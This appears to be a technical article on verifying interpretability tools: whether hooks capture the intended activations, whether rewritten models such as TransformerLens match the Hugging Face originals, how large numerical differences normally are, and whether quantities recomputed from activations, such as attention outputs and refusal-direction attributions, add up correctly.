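| Skipping a layer preserves causality | Skipping the layer next to it would too |

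Dumas doesn't define causality in the last check. It presumably means that each position still depends only on itself and earlier positions.

Another limitation, described in the nnterp documentation (NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing*), is that a model may alter its attention weights after nnterp captures them but before using them, so the captured weights may not be the ones that affect the output. NDIF, a project for running experiments on remote models, recommends printing the model's code around the capture point. Its *Adding Support for Your Model* also advises users who add a new model not to place hooks inside conditional statements, where the code may not always run.

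nnterp warns users whose library versions it has not tested, and they can then run the tests themselves. Users who delay loading the weights skip some of the tests. NDIF suggests that even an untested architecture is "probably working correctly" if it loads successfully. That may be true of names and shapes, but a study that makes claims about one particular layer needs better evidence.

### Changing a value to test its location

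nnterp's most informative check changes a value and tests whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the tool may be reading a copy that the model never uses. The edit should be large, and the researcher should compare logits instead of tokens.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) ran a test of this kind before studying how irrelevant details in physics problems affect language models' confidence. They edited activations in two models and recorded how much a logit changed.

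| Model | Access to activations | Change in logit | Checks recorded as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TransformerLens | 30.55 | Extraction, editing, determinism |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TransformerLens | 25.72 | Extraction, editing, determinism |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Direct hooks | Not applicable | Log-probability, determinism |

If the other logits stay the same, a change of 30.55 in a token's logit alters its odds by a factor of more than 18 trillion, so the edits clearly reached the output. But the paper includes no prediction of how large the change should be, and an edit to a neighbouring layer might have had a similar effect.

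The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. Mishra and colleagues state that they validated extraction and editing for each model, but their table records neither for DeepSeek. They still train a probe on DeepSeek's activations and report a score of 0.703. DeepSeek normally marks its written reasoning with special tags, but the validation prompt didn't produce any, so they never confirmed their assumption about where the reasoning occurs. They write that no result depends on this assumption, but they repeat the caveat in the main text when comparing DeepSeek's sensitivity to different kinds of irrelevant detail, so that comparison may well depend on it.

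An active test is much stronger if the researcher can predict the exact result. Suppose prompts A and B have the same number of tokens. The researcher captures the residual stream after layer 12 at every position while running the model on B, then runs it on A and replaces A's stream at the same point with the captured one. In a standard transformer, every later layer receives exactly what it received for B, so all the logits should equal B's. If the tool captured only the attention output, or mixed up the positions, the logits almost certainly won't match.

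The tool still passes this swap test if it both reads and writes at layer 13 but calls it layer 12. To test the label, the researcher can double the weights of layer 12's MLP output matrix, finding the matrix by its name in the original model. The readings labeled 0 to 11 should stay identical, and the reading labeled 12 should change. If the first change appears under the label 11, the labels are off by one.

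Changing a single token similarly tests whether the tool reads the right positions. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the activations should stay identical before that token and first change at it. With 512 tokens of uncorrected padding, as in the worst cases in Subhnil and colleagues' data, the first change would appear 512 positions late.

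## Does a rewritten model match the original?

A tool that runs on rewritten model code can capture that code's values correctly even if the code differs slightly from the original model. The researcher therefore has to compare the rewritten code with the original before using any reading.

### From a rewrite to a wrapper

Researchers rewrite models so that the same analysis code works on all of them. With HookedTransformer, the older system in the TransformerLens library, contributors mapped every architecture into a single program. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library's developers gave up this system mainly because adding new models took too much work. By version 2.0, the library supported only about two dozen model families.

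Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own code inside a wrapper. Each architecture needs an adapter that records where Hugging Face keeps each part of the model. The wrapper then attaches hooks at those places, with the same names across architectures. At launch, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

A wrapper still needs a parity check against the original model, because adapters convert the layout of the weights and sometimes reimplement a calculation. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* warns about the order of operations, changes in numerical precision inside softmax, and parts of the original code that run only under certain conditions. The check also needs repeating after updates. According to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding agents, any minor release of Hugging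 Face's Transformers library can break an adapter.

HookedTransformer still works in version 3, and many published studies used it. However, TransformerLens' *Contributing* reports that the tests of whole HookedTransformer models are switched off because they were interfering with each other. Changes to HookedTransformer are therefore released "essentially untested" at that level. Anyone rerunning an older study on a new version should compare the rewritten model with the original again.

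### Intended differences

HookedTransformer changes a model's weights when it loads them. TransformerBridge changes them only when the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. In exact arithmetic, these changes preserve the next-token probabilities, but they alter many of the values inside the model.

The largest change involves LayerNorm, the form of normalisation in GPT-2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. Let $n$ be the vector after the division, and let the next layer multiply by a matrix $W$ and add a bias $B$. As *further comments*, a page of notes on TransformerLens, shows,

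$$(n \odot w + b)\,W + B \;=\; n\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + (bW + B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The library can therefore fold the gain and bias into the next layer's weights. Suppose $n = (1, -1)$, the gain is $(2, 0.5)$, the next layer's weights are $(3, 4)$ and there are no biases. The original computes $2 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. The folded weights are $(6, 2)$, which give $6 - 2 = 4$. The next layer's output is the same, but a hook on the normalisation step reads $(2, -0.5)$ in the original and $(1, -1)$ in the folded model.

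LayerNorm also lets the library centre the residual stream. The model subtracts the mean every time a block reads the stream, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect on any block. The library therefore removes the mean from everything the model writes to the stream. A stream of $(5, 1, 0)$ becomes $(3, -1, -2)$, and LayerNorm gives the same result for both. But the vector's length falls from 5.10 to 3.74, and the cosine similarity between the two versions is only 0.73, so a probe trained on one version may fail on the other.

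Centring is wrong for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. With a gain of one, RMSNorm turns $(5, 1, 0)$ into $(1.70, 0.34, 0)$, but turns the centred version, $(3, -1, -2)$, into $(1.39, -0.46, -0.93)$. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore includes an instruction to turn off weight centring when folding RMSNorm.

Centring the unembedding matrix subtracts the average logit from every logit, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities can change if the model has a softcap, a function $c \tanh(x/c)$ that keeps each logit $x$ between $-c$ and $c$. With a cap of 30, logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, so the first token is about 20 times as likely as the second. If centring lowers both logits by 20 before the cap is applied, the capped logits are 5.0 and 0, and the first token is about 140 times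 as likely.

The library also moves each head's value bias. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector at every position. The library adds that vector to the whole block's output bias instead.

| Change to the weights | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the normalisation weights | The next layer's output | The output of the normalisation step |
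| Centre what the model writes to the stream (LayerNorm only) | What each block reads after normalisation | The residual stream |
| Centre the unembedding matrix (no softcap) | Next-token probabilities | Logits |
| Fold the value biases | The attention block's output | The value vectors and the output of each head |

Parity therefore needs one definition for outputs and another for internal values. For outputs, the researcher can compare log-probabilities, or subtract the average from the original's logits before comparing them. *Santa Coder*, a script that compares a processed model with the Hugging Face original, uses centred logits and prints the average and maximum differences. Only the maximum can reveal an error, because both sets of logits average zero, so their average difference is zero however wrong the processed model is.

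Before comparing internal values, the researcher should apply the rewrite's change to the original model's values. For example, the rewritten model's residual stream should match the original's stream minus its mean. The same hook name can also refer to different values in different models. With compatibility mode on, `hook_attn_in` gives the stream before normalisation in most models, but in OLMo 2, which normalises in a different place, it gives the stream after attention.

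Whether to use raw or processed weights depends on the analysis. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends raw weights for comparison with Hugging Face and processed weights for direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the parts of the model that contributed to it. Processing overwrites the raw weights, so the researcher has to reload the model to get them back.

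### Comparing the two models

The procedure below follows TransformerLens' debugging guide, with the comparison of tokens in step 2 added.

1. Load both models in float32 with eager attention. Turn off dropout and all weight processing.
2. Check that both programs turn the text into the same tokens, then give both models those tokens directly.
3. Compare the logits for a single token, then for 5 to 10 tokens, then for longer inputs.
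4. If the logits differ, compare the components in the order in which the model runs them, and find the first one that differs.
5. Once the unprocessed models match, turn on the changes to the weights one at a time. The first one that creates an unexpected difference contains the fault.

Step 2 is needed because a difference in the text can have a far larger effect than any arithmetic error. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same medical questions with PyTorch and with a framework that shares no code with PyTorch. The comparison exposed 17 faults. The worst was a difference in how the two programs formatted the text, which changed the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of the arithmetic faults. Settings files also aren't always reliable evidence of the tokens. Cohere's tokenizer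 adds a start token even though its settings specify none.

Single-token inputs are easy to debug, and according to the TransformerLens guide, they already expose most adapter bugs. But they cannot test the attention weights. With only one token to attend to, softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the queries and keys have no effect on the logits. A model with completely wrong queries could therefore pass the guide's quick check, which tests whether the two models' logits for one token differ by less than 0.0001. Some faults appear only with much longer inputs. For example, if a model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, a mistake in the window's size has no effect until the text is longer than the window.

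The usual order for step 4 is the embedding, the queries, keys and values, the attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream after each layer, and the logits. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs` module automates much of this and reports the maximum, mean and percentiles of the difference for each component. The last entry in Hugging Face's list of residual streams will not match because it is already normalised.

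AWS Neuron's *Deep dive*, a guide to testing models rewritten for Amazon's AI chips, distinguishes two patterns of error. If the error is large at one component but returns to normal at the next, the comparison probably misaligned the two models' values. If the error stays large at every later component, the first component where it appeared probably contains a real fault.

*Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (Bakshi, 2025) compared two copies of the small model SmolLM2-135M, one loaded directly in bfloat16 and the other loaded in float32 and then converted to bfloat16. All 273 weight arrays matched, but the logits did not. The largest difference between the two copies' layer outputs grew from 0.0625 at the first layer to 6.0 at the thirtieth.

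Bakshi thought this looked like ordinary rounding error but left the cause open. The most likely cause is that the later conversion rounded the stored rotation frequencies to bfloat16, while direct loading kept them in float32. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values were identical, and the first difference appeared after attention. Across the prompt's three tokens, 34.6% of the logits matched exactly, which is close to one-third. The logits printed for the first token all matched, while nearly all of those printed for the other two differed. The first token is also the only one whose queries and keys the model rotates by an angle of zero, so rounding the frequencies wouldn't affect it. The frequencies are not among the saved weights, so comparing the weights couldn't reveal the problem.

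### How common faults show up

TransformerLens lists the usual causes of a mismatch in order of frequency, with wrong rotary settings first. For vectors of $d$ entries, the model rotates pair $j$ of a query or key at position $p$ by the angle

$$p \times \text{base}^{-2j/d}$$

The base used to compute rotary position embeddings differs between models. In a query or key with 128 entries, pair 32 at position 100 rotates by 1 radian if the base is 10,000, but by only 0.14 radians if it is 500,000. If the rewritten model uses the wrong base, its queries and keys still match the original's before the rotation, but its attention weights and logits are wrong.

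A missing softcap on the logits is harder to notice in the generated text. With a cap of 30, a logit of 40 becomes 26.1 and a logit of 10 becomes 9.6. The cap never changes the order of the logits, so under greedy decoding a model without it produces the same text but with the wrong probabilities. Some models also cap their attention scores. If the rewritten model omits that cap, a head may put nearly all its weight on a single token.

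Normalisation divides by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the mean square of the entries (after subtracting the mean, in LayerNorm) and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This constant is named `variance_epsilon` in Llama's code and `eps` in most other models, so an adapter that looks for the wrong name may use the wrong value. The resulting error is largest where activations are small. For example, if the rewritten model uses 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, the output changes by 4.2% when $v$ is 0.0001, but by only 0.00045% when $v$ is 1, which is easy to mistake for rounding.

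This constant has caused a problem in practice. The post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes a version of GPT-2 that works without LayerNorm. A reader posted code for loading that model into TransformerLens. The code has to set the constant by hand in each block because the library overwrites it. A large enough constant makes the denominator almost fixed, so the step no longer normalises. Without the correction, the library would normalise activations in a model trained to work without normalisation.

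Some faults appear only after weight processing. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by the square root of their width, or 48 for a width of 2,304. Hugging Face's code does this while the model runs, so a wrapper with unprocessed weights scales the embeddings correctly. Weight processing starts from the stored, unscaled embeddings, so an adapter that doesn't first multiply them by 48 will give wrong results in compatibility mode.

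### How large a difference is normal

Based on experience with TransformerBridge, TransformerLens gives these sizes for the largest difference from Hugging Face's version in a single forward pass. SDPA is PyTorch's built-in attention function, which can use fused kernels.

| Format and attention | Normal difference |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | Below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| float32, SDPA | Below 0.0005 |
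| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

These limits suit a wrapper, which mostly runs the original's own code, but the bfloat16 limit would be far too strict for an independent rewrite. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, so a single rounding step in a logit of that size would exceed the limit. In Bakshi's test, the logits of two copies of the same model differed by 0.076 on average.

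The limits can also be too loose to catch an error. A wrong normalisation constant may change the logits by less than 0.00005, and rounding can change them by as much. The TransformerLens project tells contributors never to call a difference "fp noise" (floating-point rounding) without evidence.

### The float64 test

Running both models again in float64 gives the best evidence. If rounding caused a difference of 0.00004 in float32, the difference should fall by about eight orders of magnitude, to around 10⁻¹³. If a wrong constant or formula caused it, the difference will stay near 0.00004.

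The test can wrongly suggest a bug if part of the code always uses a lower precision. Hugging Face's Llama code, for example, normalises activations and computes rotation angles in float32, whatever format the rest of the model uses. If the rewritten model does these steps in float64, the two models' results for them will still differ by about as much as in float32, even though both use the same formulas. The overall difference may therefore hardly shrink.

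To rule out a hard-coded conversion to float32, the researcher can search both programs for such conversions and change them to float64 for the test. The researcher can also compare the programs component by component. If the float64 difference first appears at a normalisation step and is about one part in ten million, a hard-coded conversion is the likely cause.

Comparing the models in float64 can also miss a fault that exists only at low precision. Suppose the original runs in bfloat16 but computes softmax in float32, while the rewritten model computes softmax in bfloat16 too. The two agree almost perfectly in float64, so a researcher would correctly attribute their bfloat16 difference to rounding, but could miss that the rewritten model rounds more than the original. A study that runs the rewritten model in bfloat16 would then measure a less accurate model than the original.

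AWS Neuron has a test for this. It runs the original in both float32 and bfloat16 and the rewritten model in bfloat16, all on the same input, and calculates

$$R = \frac{\lVert \text{rewritten}_{\text{bf16}} - \text{original}_{\text{fp32}} \rVert}{\lVert \text{original}_{\text{bf16}} - \text{original}_{\text{fp32}} \rVert}$$

$R$ is the rewritten model's error divided by the error that bfloat16 causes in the original. If those errors are 0.021 and 0.020, $R$ is 1.05 and the model passes because it is within AWS's limit of 1.2. If the rewritten model's error is 0.05 instead, $R$ is 2.5, which AWS associates with a missing multiplier or a step computed at too low a precision. Values far above 10 usually mean a wrong or missing formula.

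An $R$ below 1 means the rewritten model is more accurate than the original. This can happen if the two use different attention functions. PyTorch's unfused version of SDPA, for example, calculates in float32 or TF32 even when its inputs are 16-bit.

This pass mark doesn't depend on the errors of the model under test, but $R$ is much less sensitive than the float64 test. If a bug's error is unrelated in direction to the rounding error, the size of the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. A bug whose error is about 65% as large as the rounding error therefore still gives an $R$ below 1.2. Researchers who plan to work in bfloat16 should use the float64 test to look for wrong formulas and $R$ to look for lost precision.

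### What verify_models checks

TransformerLens tests its adapters with a program called `verify_models`. It normally runs four phases, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes.

| Phase | What it tests | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TransformerBridge against Hugging Face, with raw weights | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks and gradients, and TransformerBridge against HookedTransformer, with raw weights | 75%, including the logit and loss tests |
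| 3 | The same comparison with processed weights | 75%, including the logit and loss tests |
| 4 | How readable the model's text is, as scored by GPT-2 | 50%, but a lower score doesn't fail the model |

If Phase 1 passes and Phase 3 fails, the fault is probably in the weight processing. Optional phases then test each change to the weights alone and in combination. For Phase 3, the program can also reuse the float32 logits it saved from Hugging Face's model in Phase 1, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils module*. Agreement with these logits is stronger evidence than agreement with HookedTransformer, which is itself a rewrite of the original model.

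A passing model may still have faults that matter to a particular study. A model can pass Phases 2 and 3 even if up to a quarter of the tests fail, as long as the logits and loss match, and one of those failures could involve the hook the researcher needs. TransformerLens recommends reading the scores as well as the final status, and warns that a Phase 4 score below 100% on a small model can indicate a real bug.

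The program uses one standard text unless the user supplies another, so a researcher who studies long prompts should supply a long text. It needs enough memory to hold two copies of the model, which is about 56 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters in float32. It does not cover Mamba or other state-space models, which process text without attention. TransformerLens tests its Mamba adapters separately and reports that their forward pass matches Hugging Face's bit for bit.

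### When a small error selects a different expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. Suppose the model uses two experts per token, and the second and third highest scores are 1.0003 and 1.0001. If rounding raises the lower score by 0.0003, the third expert replaces the second. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives the example of two programs running the same model weights, where one chooses experts 2 and 7 and the other chooses 2 and 8. The layer's output can then change by far more than the rounding error, which may change the experts chosen in later layers.

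In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then processed the same tokens in Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts.

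When they forced Megatron to use the expert choices recorded in SGLang, the divergence fell to 0.00075, which suggests that different expert choices caused about half of the original divergence. This is better evidence than the comparison with Qwen3-8B because only the routing changed. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that the same method reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%.

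Researchers can test a rewritten model by forcing it to use the original's expert choices. If the two models then match closely, the rest of the rewritten model's arithmetic is probably right. Forcing the choices would hide a faulty router, so researchers should also compare the router scores. When the choices aren't forced, the rewritten model should pick a different expert only where the original's router scores were nearly tied.

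TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the absolute error in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Mistral, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It recommends using raw weights and a more precise number format to reduce the error. The standard deviation is hard to interpret without the largest errors, because many tokens may barely change while a few change a lot. Ma and colleagues found that tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved between programs were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model they tested as in Qwen3-8B. A parity report for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore include the largest error and the share of tokens that went to different experts.

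### Which original counts

Most of these comparisons treat Hugging Face's code as the original, but it may be a rewrite too. According to Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, outside developers and researchers contributed many of the models in its library. A wrapper reproduces any mistake in the code it wraps, so even a perfect match with Hugging Face's code would not reveal the mistake. Comparison with an independently written program might, although Tran and Dang point to older research showing that separately written programs often share mistakes.

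Llama has two versions that could count as the original, Meta's and Hugging Face's. MindFormers' *LLaMA 迁移指南*, a Chinese guide to moving Llama to another framework, warns that the two apply the rotation differently and come with different weight files. Meta's code rotates neighbouring entries together, while Hugging Face's pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. Each version gives the right attention scores with its own weights but not with the other's. The entries of the queries and keys are in a different order in each version, so comparing them one by one would suggest a fault even when both versions are working correctly.

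Software for serving models often reimplements them too. vLLM, for example, computes the queries, keys and values in one combined multiplication. In the forum question *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user compared vLLM with the Hugging Face implementation on OPT-125M in float16. The log-probabilities of 28 tokens differed by 0.00002 to 0.0065, which was enough to change the user's results on a later task. In float32, the differences were "almost negligible".

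The comparison itself caused some of the difference. The user's script calculated Hugging Face's log-probabilities in float16, and for 17 of the 28 tokens the difference is no larger than rounding at that step could produce. Converting the logits to float32 before calculating the log-probabilities would have avoided this rounding error.

The right reference depends on what the study claims. For claims about how a deployed system behaves, it is the serving software with its usual settings, and for claims about what the trained weights compute, the best reference is the developer's own code in float32. The researcher should choose the reference before comparing results, to avoid the temptation to pick the version that gives the clearer finding.

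When research and serving software produce different outputs, the researcher should first run both in float32 with the same tokens. If the difference nearly disappears, both programs probably implement the same model. If it remains, at least one program has a fault or a different setting, and comparing both with the developer's code, component by component, should show which. Until the source of the difference is found, any finding applies only to the program that produced it.

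## Do quantities recomputed from activations match the model's own?

Even when the model matches the original and the tool captures the right activations, the tool can still miscalculate quantities from them. Many tools report quantities that the model never computes, so these can't be checked against the model directly. The usual solution is to take a related quantity that the model does compute, recompute it from the captured activations by the same steps, and compare the result with the model's own value.

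navi-SAD needs this kind of check. As Project Navi's *The SAD Instrument* explains, the tool calculates each head's output twice, once with ordinary softmax attention and once with linear attention, a simpler formula that Mistral doesn't use. The reading for a head is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two outputs. Mistral computes only the softmax version, so that is the one Gate 1 tests.

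### Recomputing attention in navi-SAD

Project Navi's *Gate 1* describes the calculation, which the tool repeats in every layer:

1. Capture the queries, keys and values after the model has applied its position encoding, and convert copies of them to float32.
2. Repeat the keys and values so that every query has a set to work with. Mistral has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set.
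3. Take the newest token's query in each head, and compute its scores, its softmax weights and the resulting mixture of values.
4. Join the 32 heads' outputs into one long vector.
5. Convert that vector to float16 and pass it through the model's own output projection.
6. Convert the result and the model's own attention output to float32, and compare them.

The order of repetition in step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the eight sets are A to H, the list should begin AAAABBBB, but a similar PyTorch command repeats ABCDEFGH four times. Both lists have 32 entries, so the program would still run with the wrong order, but 28 of the 32 query heads would use the wrong keys and values.

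Project Navi also warns that in step 4 the program has to arrange the numbers by token before joining the heads. Suppose there are two tokens and each head outputs one number per token. Head 1 gives 1 and 2, and head 2 gives 3 and 4, so the newest token's vector should be (2, 4). A program that skips the rearrangement leaves the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and gives the newest token (3, 4). Gate 1 can't detect this mistake, because it recomputes only one token, and with one token both orders give the same vector.

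Testing only the newest token makes sense for navi-SAD, which takes its readings there, but a researcher who reuses the code for whole texts needs a new check with several tokens. The adapted code would also need a mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones, which is unnecessary for the newest token alone.

A tool that captures queries and keys after the position encoding does not have to reproduce steps such as normalisation, which differ between models. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 and 3 normalise the queries of all heads together, while Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 normalise each head's separately. Suppose two heads have queries (1, 1) and (7, 7). With gains of one, normalising them together gives (0.2, 0.2) and (1.4, 1.4), but normalising them separately gives (1, 1) for both. A tool that recomputes queries from the residual stream therefore has to normalise them the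 same way the model does.

Gate 1's worst relative L2 error, 0.00184, is about four times the largest error from rounding one number to float16. Several rounding steps could easily produce an error this size, so the test could miss a small mistake in the formula. Running the model in float32 would make the test much more sensitive.

In *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact*, Huang, Chlon and Chlon (2026) rewrote the attention formula and compared it with the standard one in float32, using one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 texts. In float64, the two formulas agreed to within a mean squared error of about 10⁻²⁹. This is good evidence for the algebra, but both calculations used the same inputs, so they would have agreed just as well on inputs from the wrong layer.

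The comparison with the layer's own float32 output is better evidence that the calculation describes the model. The largest difference was 0.000014, while the output's entries are typically around 0.67. A 0.1% error in the formula would be obvious in this test but could pass Gate 1.

### Locating a fault

If the final comparison fails, the diagnostic cosine from just before the output projection helps the researcher work out which step went wrong.

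| Cosine before the projection | Comparison after the projection | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fails | Joining the heads, the projection, or a scaling error in the attention output |
| Low | Fails | The captured values, the repetition of keys and values, or the attention formula |
| Low | Passes | The comparison before the projection, whose two arrays may have different layouts |

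For example, a tool might forget to divide the attention scores by the square root of the head's vector length (128 in Mistral). Scores that should be 2 and 0 would then be 22.6 and 0, and the attention weights would change from 0.88 and 0.12 to almost exactly 1 and 0. The error would usually lower the cosine measured before the projection.

The researcher can also test the last steps by passing the model's own pre-projection output through the tool's code for joining heads and applying the projection. If the result matches the model's final attention output, those steps are correct and the fault is earlier.

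Gate 1 could miss a fault in a head with a very small output. Suppose a head's contribution is 0.1% as long as the layer's whole attention output, and the tool gets its sign wrong. The relative L2 error is then about 0.2%, which is within the limit of 0.2759%. But navi-SAD's readings depend only on direction, not size, so a reading that should be 0.3 would be 1.7. Such a fault is unlikely because most coding mistakes affect every head. Comparing the heads one at a time before the projection would rule it out, and Gate 1 already captures the values needed.

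Project Navi also compared the average cosine at layers 0, 16 and 31 and found that the error did not grow with depth. Each layer's recomputation starts from values captured in that layer, so errors should not accumulate from one layer to the next. Growth could mean that the tool is reusing its own results in place of the model's, or that later layers have larger attention scores, which makes rounding them more harmful.

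The depth check adds nothing as a pass/fail test, because it requires each average to reach 0.999996 and every individual record already has to. It is more useful as a diagnostic, especially with the relative L2 error for all 32 layers. Errors of 0.0002, 0.0009 and 0.0018 in early, middle and late layers would all pass, but the researcher should still find out why the error grows with depth.

### The linear half of the calculation

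Gate 1 doesn't test the linear attention that makes up the other half of every reading. To compute it, navi-SAD applies a function $f$ to each entry of the queries and keys, where $f(x)$ is $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. Position $j$ then gets the weight

$$\frac{f(q)\cdot f(k_j)}{\sum_i f(q)\cdot f(k_i)}$$

In one example, the query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Softmax attention gives the two positions weights of 0.804 and 0.196, and linear attention gives them 0.742 and 0.258. The reading, 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs, is 0.0046.

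PyTorch's built-in ELU function equals $f$ minus 1, so a programmer has to add 1 to get $f$. If the programmer forgets, the linear weights in this example become 2.72 and −1.72 and the reading rises to 0.305. Gate 1 would still give the same result because its calculation doesn't use $f$.

A small example worked by hand, like this one, is a good test of the linear half. Some other tests are weaker. For example, a text with only one token should give a reading of zero because both formulas put all the weight on that token, but the version without the 1 also gives zero.

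Researchers can sometimes test a derived quantity against the model's behaviour. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports two checks on a new implementation of J-Lens, a method that uses a matrix J to interpret activations as logits. With J set to the identity matrix, J-Lens should give the same results as an older method called the logit lens, and it matched exactly. This is little evidence that the code computes J correctly. The second check compared the code's gradients with the effects of small changes to the network, in float64, and found a largest relative error of 0.00000084. This is stronger evidence, because a wrong gradient would not have predicted how the network responded.

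### Contributions that should add up to the whole

Another common calculation divides an activation among the parts of the model that produced it. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know which parts of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write its refusal direction. This direction is the average activation for requests the model refuses minus the average for requests it complies with, both taken at the last token before its answer.

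The residual stream is a sum, so its dot product with any direction is a sum as well. If $h$ is the stream at the chosen layer, $d$ is the direction and $c_k$ is what component $k$ added to the stream, then

$$d\cdot h = \sum_k d\cdot c_k, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k d\cdot c_k}{d\cdot h}$$

The components are the starting vector and every attention head and MLP up to that layer. Their contributions should add up to $h$, which a hook can capture directly, so the reconstruction ratio $R$ should be 1. In OLMo-3 it was 3.05.

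The excess came from skipping the normalisation of each block's output, a step that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes for OLMo 2 and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists for its successor:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h))$$

The OLMo 2 report prints $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ in the second formula, but in Hugging Face's code the MLP receives $h$. A tool built from the printed formula would be wrong in a different way, which is a good reason to test tools against the model instead of a description of it.

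### Correcting for the normalisation

For one token, RMSNorm amounts to multiplying each entry by a fixed number. If $\gamma$ is the learned gain and $y$ is the block's whole output before normalisation, those numbers are

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(y^2)+\epsilon}}$$

Since $g \odot (a+b) = g\odot a + g\odot b$, the tool can multiply each head's contribution by $g$ and the results will add up exactly to the normalised output. The tool has to calculate $g$ from the whole block's output, not from each head's separately.

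Suppose a block has two heads that write (7, 1) and (1, 7), and all gains are one. The block divides their sum, (8, 8), by its root mean square, 8, and adds the result, (1, 1), to the stream. The table shows the contributions to the first entry, whose true value is 1.

| Method | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Each head normalised separately | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
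| Both heads multiplied by the block's $g$ | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

With the correction, OLMo-3's ratio fell from 3.05 to 0.9999. Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1 without the correction. This supports the explanation, since Llama-3.1 doesn't normalise its blocks' outputs. Reblitz-Richardson also tested the correction code on its own and found it accurate to 10⁻⁹. That test could not show whether the code was applied in the right place in the model, so the ratio was still needed.

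Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would have fixed the total but not the individual shares, because each block has its own $g$. The original calculation understated the MLPs' share of the total contribution to refusal, which was 0.23 before the correction and 0.384 after it. If both figures are fractions of the summed contributions, the original calculation overstated the MLPs' absolute contribution by a factor of about 1.8 and everything else by about 3.8.

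The fault did not affect the programme's main causal experiment, which replaced activations in the running model without dividing anything into contributions. The experiment's results were identical before and after the correction.

Other models could cause the same problem. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the first Gemma models normalised only the inputs to their blocks, and later ones added normalisation after the blocks. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes a method for tracing contributions. The method assumes normalised inputs, as in GPT-2 and Pythia. The paper states this assumption clearly, but applying the method unchanged to OLMo-3 would probably inflate the contributions again.

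Names in the code can also be misleading. In Hugging Face's library, `post_attention_layernorm` acts on the attention output in OLMo-3 but on the MLP input in Llama. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026), the code stores OLMo-3's weights for this step under `ln1`, which in most models means the normalisation before attention. Reblitz-Richardson's code applies the correction only if the model has a `post_feedforward_layernorm`, which Llama lacks.

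### Pass marks on both sides

The programme's original minimum of 0.90 detects only totals that are too low, which can happen when the calculation leaves out a component. The later band, from 0.90 to 1.10, also detects totals that are too high, which can happen when a tool counts a component twice or skips a step that would have made it smaller.

The new band is still quite wide. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 both came within 0.1% of the correct total, so they would also have passed with a band from 0.99 to 1.01, which would catch faults a tenth as large. That would be a reasonable band to set before testing the next model.

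The ratio also becomes unreliable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the true contributions are 50 and −49.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the first contribution by 0.1% adds 0.05 and raises the ratio to 1.5. Chen and colleagues deal with a similar problem by setting a minimum size for the number they divide by.

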